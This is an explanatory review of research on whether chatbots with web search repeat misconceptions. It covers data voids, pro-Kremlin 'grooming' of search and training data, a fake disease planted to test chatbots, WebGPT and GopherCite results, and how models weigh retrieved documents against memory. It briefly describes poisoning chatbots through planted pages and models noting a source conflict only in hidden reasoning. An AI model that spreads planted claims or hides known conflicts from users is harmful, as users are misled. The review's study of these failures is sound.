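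The two sides also mean somewhat different things by grooming. NewsGuard includes getting pages into the search engines that chatbots use, while Alyukov and colleagues focus on getting them into training data. When an answer links to a page, the chatbot usually found it by searching, so the link is little evidence of what the chatbot was trained on.

The 5% figure is reassuring, but it comes from 13 questions on one subject. Answers that didn't support a claim could also mislead. About a third of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda sites presented them as part of "conflicting reports", which suggests a real dispute where there may be none.

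Later evidence is mixed. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied chatbots' use of pro-Kremlin sources and also attributed it to voids. The chatbots gave links to these sources far more often on questions about NATO or peace talks than on questions about Ukrainian refugees. But news organisations cover NATO and the peace talks heavily, so a shortage of accurate pages is not an obvious explanation.

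Voids can also close once accurate pages appear. A November 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports a test of two of NewsGuard's questions, including one about whether Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two questions prove little, but by then there were corrections for the chatbots to find.

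### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a topic with almost no accurate pages by inventing a disease. She called it bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screens, and put papers about it online in early 2024. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes asking chatbots about red eyelids. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, but eventually suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

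The papers on bixonimania were obvious jokes. One stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. But nobody had written a page explaining that the disease was fake, because nobody believed in it. A peer-reviewed journal then published an article that cited one of the papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to Osmanovic Thunström, this made the models more likely to treat the disease as real.

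The chatbots got bixonimania from a handful of false pages that people had written, so they did not fabricate it, though it was not a popular misconception either. A search for it could find those pages, whereas a search for the invented bookstore Storyhouse could come back empty, a sign that the subject might not exist.

Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations and gives no count of answers, so the case shows that chatbots can repeat an invented fact but not how often they do. It is also unclear whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or found it by searching. The papers are no longer online, and searches can now find accurate articles, such as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

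### Can a search engine recognise a void?

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn users about data voids and pass the warnings on to chatbots. Google has shown a banner on some searches saying that the results "may not have reliable information on this topic". In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked for the banner three times, each time running the same 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. It appeared for 301 queries (about 0.02%) in October 2023, fewer in March 2024, and none in September 2024. The quality of the results had barely changed, so the researchers suspect that Google dropped the banner.

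They also trained a model to recognise voids, which flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had. These figures don't show how common voids are in ordinary searches, because the queries came from posts that urged people to search. They do suggest that Google missed most of the voids in the sample. The banner was also erratic while it was in use, with an average of 3.2% of the queries that had it losing it within a few hours.

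Removing the bad pages wouldn't solve the problem either. Golebiewski and boyd warn that new ones can easily take their place unless someone publishes accurate pages on the subject.

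## Did the first models with web search repeat fewer misconceptions?

Two early language models with web search had opposite results on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) gave more true answers than GPT-3, the model it was built on, but DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) gave fewer than its base model. Both supported their answers with quotes from web pages, so quoting a source did not by itself prevent misconceptions.

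### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first built a text-only browser that GPT-3 could operate. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the visible part of the current page and its earlier actions. It replied with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotes, so a correction it had read but not quoted was no longer in its input.

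Contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. For each test question, the largest WebGPT wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. Almost all the training questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

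On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. In Lin and colleagues' original test, the best GPT-3 model without search scored 58% and 21%. Every size of WebGPT that Nakano and colleagues tested beat every size of GPT-3 on both measures. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3.

Much of GPT-3's 58% came from a prompt that encouraged it to decline to answer when unsure. With that prompt, it answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, including the one about smashing a mirror. WebGPT began its answer to that question by warning that you might cut yourself and people might be angry with you.

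WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. One question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. GPT-3 gave a harmless answer, declining to comment, but WebGPT falsely answered that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". The team chose the mirror and wish examples by hand to show a success and a failure, so the examples don't show how common either was. The team suspects that WebGPT picked bad sources because TruthfulQA's questions were so unlike the ones it was trained on.

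### GopherCite

GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), used a simpler kind of search. It sent the user's question to Google unchanged and read long extracts from the top results. It wrote each candidate answer from a single page, together with a quote that software forced to match the page word for word. A reward model then chose among the candidates, 16 per question in the TruthfulQA test.

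Human raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quoted evidence supported it. The model did well on ordinary factual questions. On a small set of real Google queries, raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported.

Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on TruthfulQA to be plausible and supported by the quotes that came with them. Raters also scored the same answers for truth, without the quotes but with TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers. Only 22.4% were true, compared with 31.0% for Gopher, the base model without search. Even if every true answer was also plausible and supported, at least 36.9% of the answers were plausible and supported but false.

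### Supported but false

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Neither page was wrong, but the model treated a slogan and a plot summary as statements about the real world, and raters accepted the quotes as support.

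Raters did reject some answers of this kind. When asked about the lines on your palm, GopherCite found a satirical article and answered that they mean "you are a heartless pig". Raters marked this answer as neither plausible nor supported.

Menick and colleagues attribute supported but false answers to metaphor, satire and fiction, but they don't count how many came from such pages. Others may have come from pages that sincerely repeat a myth, and those answers would pass a test of support even more easily. Lake Jackson's advice, for example, fully supports the false answer about body heat.

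Under the raters' instructions, an answer was unsupported if the rater happened to know it was false. Raters' comments suggest they knew the odd answers weren't literally true but passed them anyway, so clearer instructions might have led them to reject the Red Bull answer. Clearer instructions would help less with popular misconceptions, because raters may believe them too.

Requiring a model to quote a source can also rule out the correct answer. If no page states that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, the model can't quote support for the correct answer, but it can easily quote the slogan. The same problem arises with folk remedies that nobody has debunked. But for the famous myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite found a page debunking it and correctly answered "all of it".

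### Why the results differed

Much of the difference comes from how often each model avoided the question. In the table below, the last two columns follow from the first two by subtraction.

| Model | True (%) | True and informative (%) | True but uninformative (%) | False (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no search | 58 | 21 | 37 | 42 | Lin and colleagues |
| WebGPT | 75 | 54 | 21 | 25 | Nakano and colleagues |
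| Gopher, no search | 31.0 | 21.2 | 9.8 | 69.0 | Menick and colleagues |
| GopherCite | 22.4 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 77.6 | Menick and colleagues |

Slightly more of GopherCite's answers than Gopher's were both true and informative, but its overall score fell because it almost never gave evasive answers, which TruthfulQA counts as true. DeepMind had trained it to answer every question directly, while some of the human examples that WebGPT learned from were evasive. Even so, far more of WebGPT's answers than GPT-3's were both true and informative, and far fewer were false, so its improvement did not come from evasion.

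GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. On the Google queries, declining about 30% of the questions raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 80% to over 90%. Declining would probably help less with myths, because the reward model had learned to predict which answers raters would find convincing, and a myth with a good quote can convince them.

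The two teams also treated sources differently. Nakano and colleagues credit WebGPT's results to Bing's filtering and to their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources. Their contractors rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were, and counted a claim as supported only if it had a reliable source or was common knowledge. The exception for common knowledge is risky because raters can mistake a popular myth for common knowledge. DeepMind's team gave its model whatever Google returned, and its definition of "supported" did not mention the page's reliability.

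Bing's filtering is unlikely to explain the gap between the two systems, because GopherCite used Google, which returned fewer conspiracy pages than Bing in the audits described earlier. OpenAI's browser did remove all Reddit and Quora results to stop the model copying answers from those sites, and this may have removed some myths. To prevent cheating, it also blocked pages that shared a ten-word phrase with the question, which could have hidden a debunking page that repeated a long question.

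WebGPT could also search again and combine quotes from several pages, while each GopherCite answer used one quote from one page. For the body heat question, one candidate answer might quote Lake Jackson and another the Cleveland Clinic. The reward model received only the answers and their quotes, and each quote would fully support its answer. Neither team varied these features one at a time on TruthfulQA, so we can't tell how much each one mattered.

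The 75% and the 22.4% are not directly comparable, because the base models were different and different people scored the answers under different instructions. In OpenAI's own comparison, software scored GPT-3's answers, but people scored WebGPT's because the software was not designed for answers like those. The team also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. This left about 3% of them blank, which counted as true, and may have removed false statements that came later in an answer. Each system's change from its base model is better evidence than the gap between the two systems, but 17 points is only a rough estimate of WebGPT's gain.

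### Training on better text

Later researchers tried building reliable text into the model's training. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) tested RETRO, a type of model that receives related passages throughout training as well as when it answers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a RETRO model with 1.5 billion parameters chose the true answer 24.8% of the time, compared with 23.4% for a similar model without retrieval, a difference of about 11 of the 817 questions.

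The researchers suggest that the gain was small because a passage can't answer some TruthfulQA questions, such as "Are you an artificial intelligence?" Another possible reason is that RETRO retrieved passages from its own training data, so they could contain the same myths it had learned. Retrieving from Wikipedia instead gave 24.2%, which doesn't support that explanation, though the difference is only about five questions.

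In Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, the model does not search at all. Their method, quote-tuning, trains it to reproduce passages of Wikipedia from memory. The model writes several answers to each question, and software scores each answer by how much of it appears word for word in Wikipedia:

score = (25-character strings in the answer that appear in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

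The researchers then pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and train the model to make the high-scoring one more likely. For Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, the average score on a set of Google queries rose from 34.9% to 54.5%.

On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The tuned model declined to answer somewhat more often, but that can't explain a rise in informative true answers. Zhang and colleagues think the model became more truthful because Wikipedia is fairly reliable. This is plausible, but they ran this test on only one model.

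The score doesn't measure truth. The phrase "heat is lost through the head" is long enough to count as a quote, and it counts equally whether the Wikipedia sentence containing it asserts the claim or denies it. A model could therefore build a false answer from accurate sentences and still score well.

### Tests of newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a current chatbot on the same misconception questions with live web search on and off. Koopman and Zuccon (2025) came closest in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*. They asked four models whether 50 popular claims about psychology were true, such as the claim that people are either left-brained or right-brained. They then repeated the questions, adding one passage that BM25 retrieved from a fixed collection of web text.

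Without a passage, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labeled 8% of the myths true, while Llama 3.3 labeled 22% true and GPT-4o 24%. With a passage, Llama 4 labeled none true, but Gemini's rate rose to 10%, a difference of one myth. The passages generally lowered the rate, though only slightly for some models.

Because every statement on the list counts as false, a passage that only made a model more sceptical would also improve its score. Some of the official answers are debatable too. For example, the list counts the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people as a myth. The results also depended heavily on what the passage said. When Koopman and Zuccon replaced the web passage with one that a language model had written to support the myth, Gemini accepted 51% of the myths and Llama 4 accepted 4%.

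Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also tested language models on the 150 health questions described earlier. The models answered about 80% correctly, and adding retrieved evidence improved the accuracy of smaller models by up to 30%. This is encouraging because the questions come from a competition on health misinformation, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Tests of live search on newer models use ordinary factual questions, where search can help a lot. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) used 783 questions about facts tied to a date, such as who held a post in a certain year. A model that gets these wrong is usually missing the fact rather than repeating a misconception. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%.

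Search made less difference in *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions people had actually asked chatbots. On a factual accuracy scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 0.867 to 0.916 with search, GPT-5.4 barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. *WildSEEK* did not specifically select questions about misconceptions, and its automated fact-checker also looked for evidence on Google, so it could have accepted a myth that many pages repeat.

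## When does a model ignore a correction it has retrieved?

A model that starts with a false answer usually changes it when given a single document that clearly corrects it. The model is more likely to keep the false answer if it was initially confident or if another document supports that answer. A correction also seems to fail more often when it mentions the model's wrong answer. This is a problem for debunking pages, which have to state the myth.

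### Swapped names

Researchers usually measure how a model handles a knowledge conflict by asking it each question twice, first closed-book and then with a document that supports a different answer. They count how often the model switches.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a variation on this method. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the country had fought Germany. The team summarised such results as a memorisation ratio:

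memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substituted answer to 50 and some other answer to 20, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Models trained on real Google queries gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for models trained on questions about news articles. Larger models ignored the passage more often. On questions seen in training, the rate rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

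Training explains part of this. Each training question came with a passage that a search system had chosen, and some passages didn't contain the answer. The worse the search system, the more the trained model relied on memory, presumably because it had learned that the passages were often useless. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on test questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

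In these tests, the model's prior was right and the document was wrong, so a model that ignored the document gave the better answer. When a page corrects a myth, the prior is wrong, and a model that ignores the page repeats the myth. Swapping a single name also leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, which can reveal the swap.

### Coherent documents

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models had ignored the altered passages because the passages made little sense. In one example, a passage called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The team therefore had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting the other answer. On questions such as who produced a certain film, the memorisation ratio was below 9% for seven of the eight models when they received only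 two such passages.

More recent models also follow coherent text. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared a one-line false statement with a fluent passage making the same claim. All 31 models tested were more likely to give the false answer with the passage than with the one-line statement, with a median rise of 19 percentage points.

Models were much less likely to change their answer when at least one passage supported it. The table shows memorisation ratios from Xie and colleagues' experiment, by the number of passages that supported the model's answer.

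| Model | 0 of 2 passages (%) | 1 of 3 (%) | 1 of 2 (%) | 2 of 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 91.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |

GPT-4 kept its own answer half the time even when two of three passages contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although ChatGPT chose its own answer slightly less than half the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it. The bias was stronger for well-known subjects, and GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular ones.

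A search about body heat could easily produce this kind of split. If a model's prior favors the myth and it retrieves both Lake Jackson's advice and the Cleveland Clinic's article, one of the two pages supports that prior. The prior may also be strong, because training text mentions popular myths often, as it does popular subjects.

Some of the models' initial answers in this experiment were wrong, so the contradicting passages included both real corrections and false claims, which the table combines. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also found that models favoured the original answer when only some of their documents contradicted it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that source labels and repetition matter too.

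### Confidence and implausible documents

A useful test has to include both true and false documents, because a model that ignored every document would never be misled by the false ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each question came with either the original document or a version containing a wrong answer, with errors ranging from slight to absurd.

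The models followed wrong documents much more often than they ignored correct ones. When their own answer was wrong and the document was right, the models kept their answer only 4% to 7% of the time. They gave the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time, and otherwise gave a third answer. When their own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

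The team measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its closed-book answer. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. A model that is 90% confident would follow the document 4 to 18 points less often than one that is 50% confident. This is reasonable if confident answers are usually right, but a model may be both confident and wrong about a popular myth.

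Models also followed documents less often when the altered answer was further from the truth. For a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation, the correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 30 mg or 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Rejecting implausible numbers works well when the model's prior is roughly right, as it was in Wu and colleagues' study. When the prior is a myth, the same behavior could lead the model to reject the correction. If a model believes that 80% of body heat leaves through the head, the correct figure of 10% will look implausible. This is an extrapolation, because Wu and colleagues did not test myths.

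Extra documents made corrections somewhat less effective. Claude Opus dropped its wrong answer and followed a correct document in 90% of cases, but in only 78% when the researchers added four more documents on similar subjects. Most of this drop came from the model giving a third answer rather than keeping its original one. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 90% to 87%.

The team also tried using confidence to settle conflicts. In the better of two versions, the system ranked the model's confidence in its closed-book answer among all its closed-book answers, ranked its confidence in its answer with the document among all such answers, and used whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, mainly because the model followed fewer false documents. But the rate at which GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%, and Llama 3's rose from 2.1% to 18.8%.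 This rate would probably be higher on questions about myths, because the method keeps confident answers whether or not they are true.

### Real corrections

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the situation that matters most for misconceptions, in which the model is wrong and a real document is right. They kept questions from six standard datasets that a model got wrong without documents, then removed any where the wrong answer didn't contradict a real passage containing the right answer. They asked the remaining questions again with that passage included. For example, one model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage stated that he caught cholera.

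The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama 2 7B did so in 1.6% of cases on average, Mixtral in 2.2% and GPT-3.5 in 3.5%. The highest rate on any one dataset was 12%, for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral switched to the right answer about 77% of the time, and most of the remaining answers were new ones that the software marked as wrong. Many of these weren't real errors. When the researchers read 100 of Mixtral's, 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct.

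When a model kept its wrong answer, the retrieved passage often contained that answer. For example, when asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model kept answering Beyoncé, although the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the passages that failed to correct the model, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of all passages. The published figures imply that, on a set of Google queries, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer about 9% of the time when the passage mentioned it and less than 1% of the time otherwise. For GPT-3.5, the gap ranged from 2 points on one dataset to 21 on another.

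Passages that mention several possible answers may simply be harder to read, so the researchers ran two further experiments. In the first, they blanked out the start of the wrong answer wherever it appeared in a passage. Models then kept that answer up to 1.8 points less often, but they didn't get more questions right. Some of the failures were apparently ordinary reading errors, which now produced a different wrong answer.

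In the second experiment, the prompt also included the model's wrong answer, placed after the passage and labelled "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer 12.5% of the time on the Google queries, up from 1.4%. Across the six datasets, the average rise was 7.9 percentage points for this model and 4.8 for the 70B version. Further training on each dataset cut the smaller model's rise to 4.3 points, but worked examples in the prompt did not remove the bias.

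Kortukov and colleagues conclude that a model's prior interferes with its reading. The second experiment would support this more strongly if it had a control that added a different wrong answer. Without one, the models may have favored any plausible name near the question, whether or not it matched their prior. The practical risk for a system that retrieves corrections is similar either way.

Real web pages often contain a model's old answer. An article about an office, for example, may name previous holders as well as the current one. Kortukov and colleagues used questions whose answers change over time, and found the model's answer on 23% to 33% of the web pages that gave the current answer. Between 44% and 62% of the model answers found on those pages were wrong.

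### Do debunking pages have this problem?

Kortukov and colleagues did not study debunking pages, so applying their result to such pages is an inference. When a model's wrong answer is a popular myth, a page that debunks the myth will nearly always contain that answer, often in the title and again in the first paragraph. If the effect carries over, debunking pages should fail to correct the model more often than pages that give only the facts.

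Repeating a myth makes a correction easier for a search to find but harder for a model to use. A page that gives the head's share of heat loss as 10% and never mentions the myth would be safer for a model to read, but a search is less likely to return it. The title of the Cleveland Clinic's page helps it rank well but also contains the model's wrong answer.

The effect may be weaker for debunking pages than for the passages in the experiment. The Super Bowl passage mentioned Beyoncé without denying that she was the main performer, whereas a good debunking page explicitly states that the myth is false. That should help, provided the model processes the denial.

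Fouilhé and colleagues directly tested a very simple form of denial. They gave Pythia models, a family of older open models, either a statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" or the same statement with "not" added, then asked for the capital. The table shows how often each model preferred the wrong city to the real capital. In the last column, about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant biology separate the denial from the question.

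| Pythia model | Wrong city asserted (%) | Wrong city denied (%) | Denied, then unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 27 | 83 |
| 2.8B | 29 | 9 | 64 |
| 12B | 51 | 9 | 26 |

The smallest model chose London just as often when the text denied it. The larger models mostly avoided the denied city when the denial came right before the question, but much less so when unrelated text came in between. With that text added, the 2.8B model chose the denied city 64% of the time, even though models of this size can usually name the real capitals. A model that already tended to give the denied answer would presumably do worse.

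Current chatbots are likely to do much better than the Pythia models, which are small and have no training as assistants. Newer models also handle negation better, as the *NevIR* results showed. A debunking page gives the right answer and the reasons for it, while these prompts gave only a denial. In Koopman and Zuccon's test on psychological myths, a retrieved web passage generally made models a little less likely to accept the myth, so naming the myth doesn't usually make a correction backfire, though it's less clear how often it makes the correction fail.

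### What happens inside the model

Some of the competition between memory and document takes place in attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found in 2023 that some heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the prompt, according to Fouilhé and colleagues. This suggested that developers could make a model follow its documents by weakening the memory heads. But Li, Chen and Tong found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer the model toward either answer.

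Fouilhé and colleagues studied when a model settles on an answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the internal state after each layer into a provisional prediction. In every model family the team tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows when one answer becomes favored, but not why.

The outcome also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When a prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B almost never preferred the memorised answer to the false one in the prompt. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the memorised answer 95% of the time. A single figure for how often a model ignores documents therefore means little without the exact prompt. Larger models generally relied more on memory, but post-training made some model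 families rely more on memory and others more on the document.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding is a method for making a model rely more on its documents. The model scores each possible next word twice, once with the document and once without it. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. A word whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The method combines the two scores like this:

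adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without the document

The developer chooses the number a. At zero, the model behaves as usual, and higher values exaggerate whatever difference the document made.

Suppose the question is whether people lose most of their body heat through the head, and a is 1. The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Prior and retrieved page | Answer | Logit without page | Logit with page | Adjusted logit |
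|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model believes the myth, retrieves Cleveland Clinic | Yes | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| | No | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Model knows the truth, retrieves Lake Jackson | Yes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| | No | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In the first case, the Cleveland Clinic's page lowers the probability of "yes" from 88% to 62%, so the model would still have answered "yes". The adjustment lowers it to 27%, and the model correctly answers "no". In the second case, Lake Jackson's page raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 38%, so the model would still have answered correctly. The adjustment raises it to 73%, and the model repeats the myth.

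The two cases are symmetric because the formula doesn't depend on which page is true. It strengthens a retrieved myth exactly as much as a retrieved correction. If the model already favors the myth and retrieves a page that repeats it, the method makes the model even more confident. The method could also make a debunking page harmful. If the model misses the denial and the page's repeated mentions of the myth raise the score for "yes", the method amplifies that increase.

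The confidence method from *ClashEval* has the opposite weakness, since it protects strong priors, including false ones. Both methods change how much weight the model gives to its prior and the retrieved documents, without any evidence about which is more accurate on the question.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice and consider a conflict. Recent tests suggest that this helps them resist false documents, but there is less evidence on whether they accept true ones.

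*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Qwen3 without reasoning on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. With misleading context added, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Consistency is evidently a poor predictor of how firmly a model will hold to an answer. The model's ability to answer related questions, such as ones about the career of the person named in the answer, was a better predictor.

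In a test where simulated peers gave misleading information, the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost less accuracy than the non-reasoning version. On questions where the model knew the related facts well, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with reasoning and 17.6 points without. Where it knew them poorly, accuracy fell by 22.6 points with reasoning and 28.8 points without. The size of the benefit may differ when the misleading information comes from retrieved web pages.

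If related knowledge makes true beliefs more stable, related misinformation may do the same for false ones. The body heat myth comes with supporting advice, such as the claim that a hat is the most important thing to wear in the cold. A model that has also learned this advice might be harder to correct than one that has learned only the myth's wrong number. This is speculation, because Xu and colleagues tested only answers that were initially correct.

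The most recent models still often follow false documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions in psychology, economics and health that all five could answer correctly without help. When a document supported a wrong answer, the models followed it in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Because the models' own answers were always right, we can't tell whether these two were better at recognising false documents or just more reluctant to change their answers. If they were just more reluctant, they would also ignore more corrections.

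In the multiple-choice tests, which also included questions from two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer. In a second test with realistic writing tasks, models pointed out nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A well-written correction is also plausible, so a model may often accept it without mentioning the conflict.

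Gemini and the two open models in the test, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning by default, so someone who asked one of these models about body heat could receive either figure without learning that the model had detected a conflict.

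## What makes a model believe one page over another?

When retrieved pages disagree, models tend to favour the page that matches the question most closely and the claim that appears most often. The publisher's name also affects which page they favour, but with real news outlets, this effect depends very little on how reliable the outlet is.

Web pages often disagree, even about questions that have only one meaning. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that 25% of such open-ended factual questions bring back contradictory pages. They also gave four models the top ten Google results for questions in the two-answer version of TruthfulQA. On more than a quarter of the questions, some pages supported the model's answer and others contradicted it. The models got 17% to 23% of those questions wrong, not much more than the 15% to 19% they got wrong overall.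 They may have known many of the answers from training, so conflicting pages could matter more for a less familiar myth.

### Relevance, references and tone

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which features of a page sway a model. They collected contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, searched Google for pages on both sides, and kept the most relevant passage from each page. A model then received one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer using only those two. Each passage faced at least five opponents, in both orders, which gave it a win rate:

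win rate = comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer / all comparisons

A passage that prevailed in 9 of 12 comparisons would have a win rate of 75%.

For four of the five models, passages with embeddings closer to the question's won more often. GPT-4 was the exception, but the analysis of GPT-4 covered only 38 passages. Readability made no difference for any model.

The researchers then edited the "yes" passages and compared each edit with a neutral one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Win rates rose substantially when they began a passage with a line saying that it was about the question and quoting the question. Adding scientific references made little difference or lowered the win rate, as did making the tone more objective, confident or technical.

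Wan and colleagues conclude that models overlook cues that people use to judge credibility. Overlooking the references is less of a failing than it sounds, because a language model had inserted them under instructions not to change the content. They therefore added no new findings, and some may not have existed. The passages also came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little information about who had published them. Adding a line that only repeats the question also made passages more convincing to the models, which is harder to defend.

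The team asked the models to rate each passage's credibility from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers followed. All five models date from 2023, so newer ones may behave differently.

If the result still holds, a page that closely matches the question benefits twice, because the search engine ranks it higher and the model then gives it more weight. Lake Jackson's sentence about body heat and the Cleveland Clinic's title have both advantages over a physiology paper that gives the right figure in technical language.

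Model-written answers also don't reliably show that their sources disagree. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini conflicting passages from Wan's collection and asked for short reports. About 51% of the claims in those reports were supported by some passages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered this share only to 50%. The measure may be too strict, since it can penalise a report that describes each side in a separate sentence.

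### Governments, newspapers and individuals

To find out whether the type of source matters, Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as the date of birth of a fictional Sarah Kim, and each named an invented source. The models had no prior about Sarah Kim, so the researchers could measure the effect of the source labels alone:

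source preference = probability of an answer with labels − probability without labels

Models generally favoured government agencies, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media accounts last. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the size of the number alone didn't explain it.

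Trusting institutions is a reasonable rule, but it can lead a model to favour a myth. Lake Jackson's page comes from a city government, the type of source these models ranked highest. The test didn't include hospitals, so it doesn't show whether a model would prefer the city or the Cleveland Clinic.

When the researchers asked the models which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually matched the models' choices but clearly contradicted them in 38 of 195 comparisons.

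### Reliable outlets and popular outlets

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 real news outlets, split equally across the six combinations of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The reliability scores combined ratings from several organisations. The experiment covered 13 models and about 670,000 trials.

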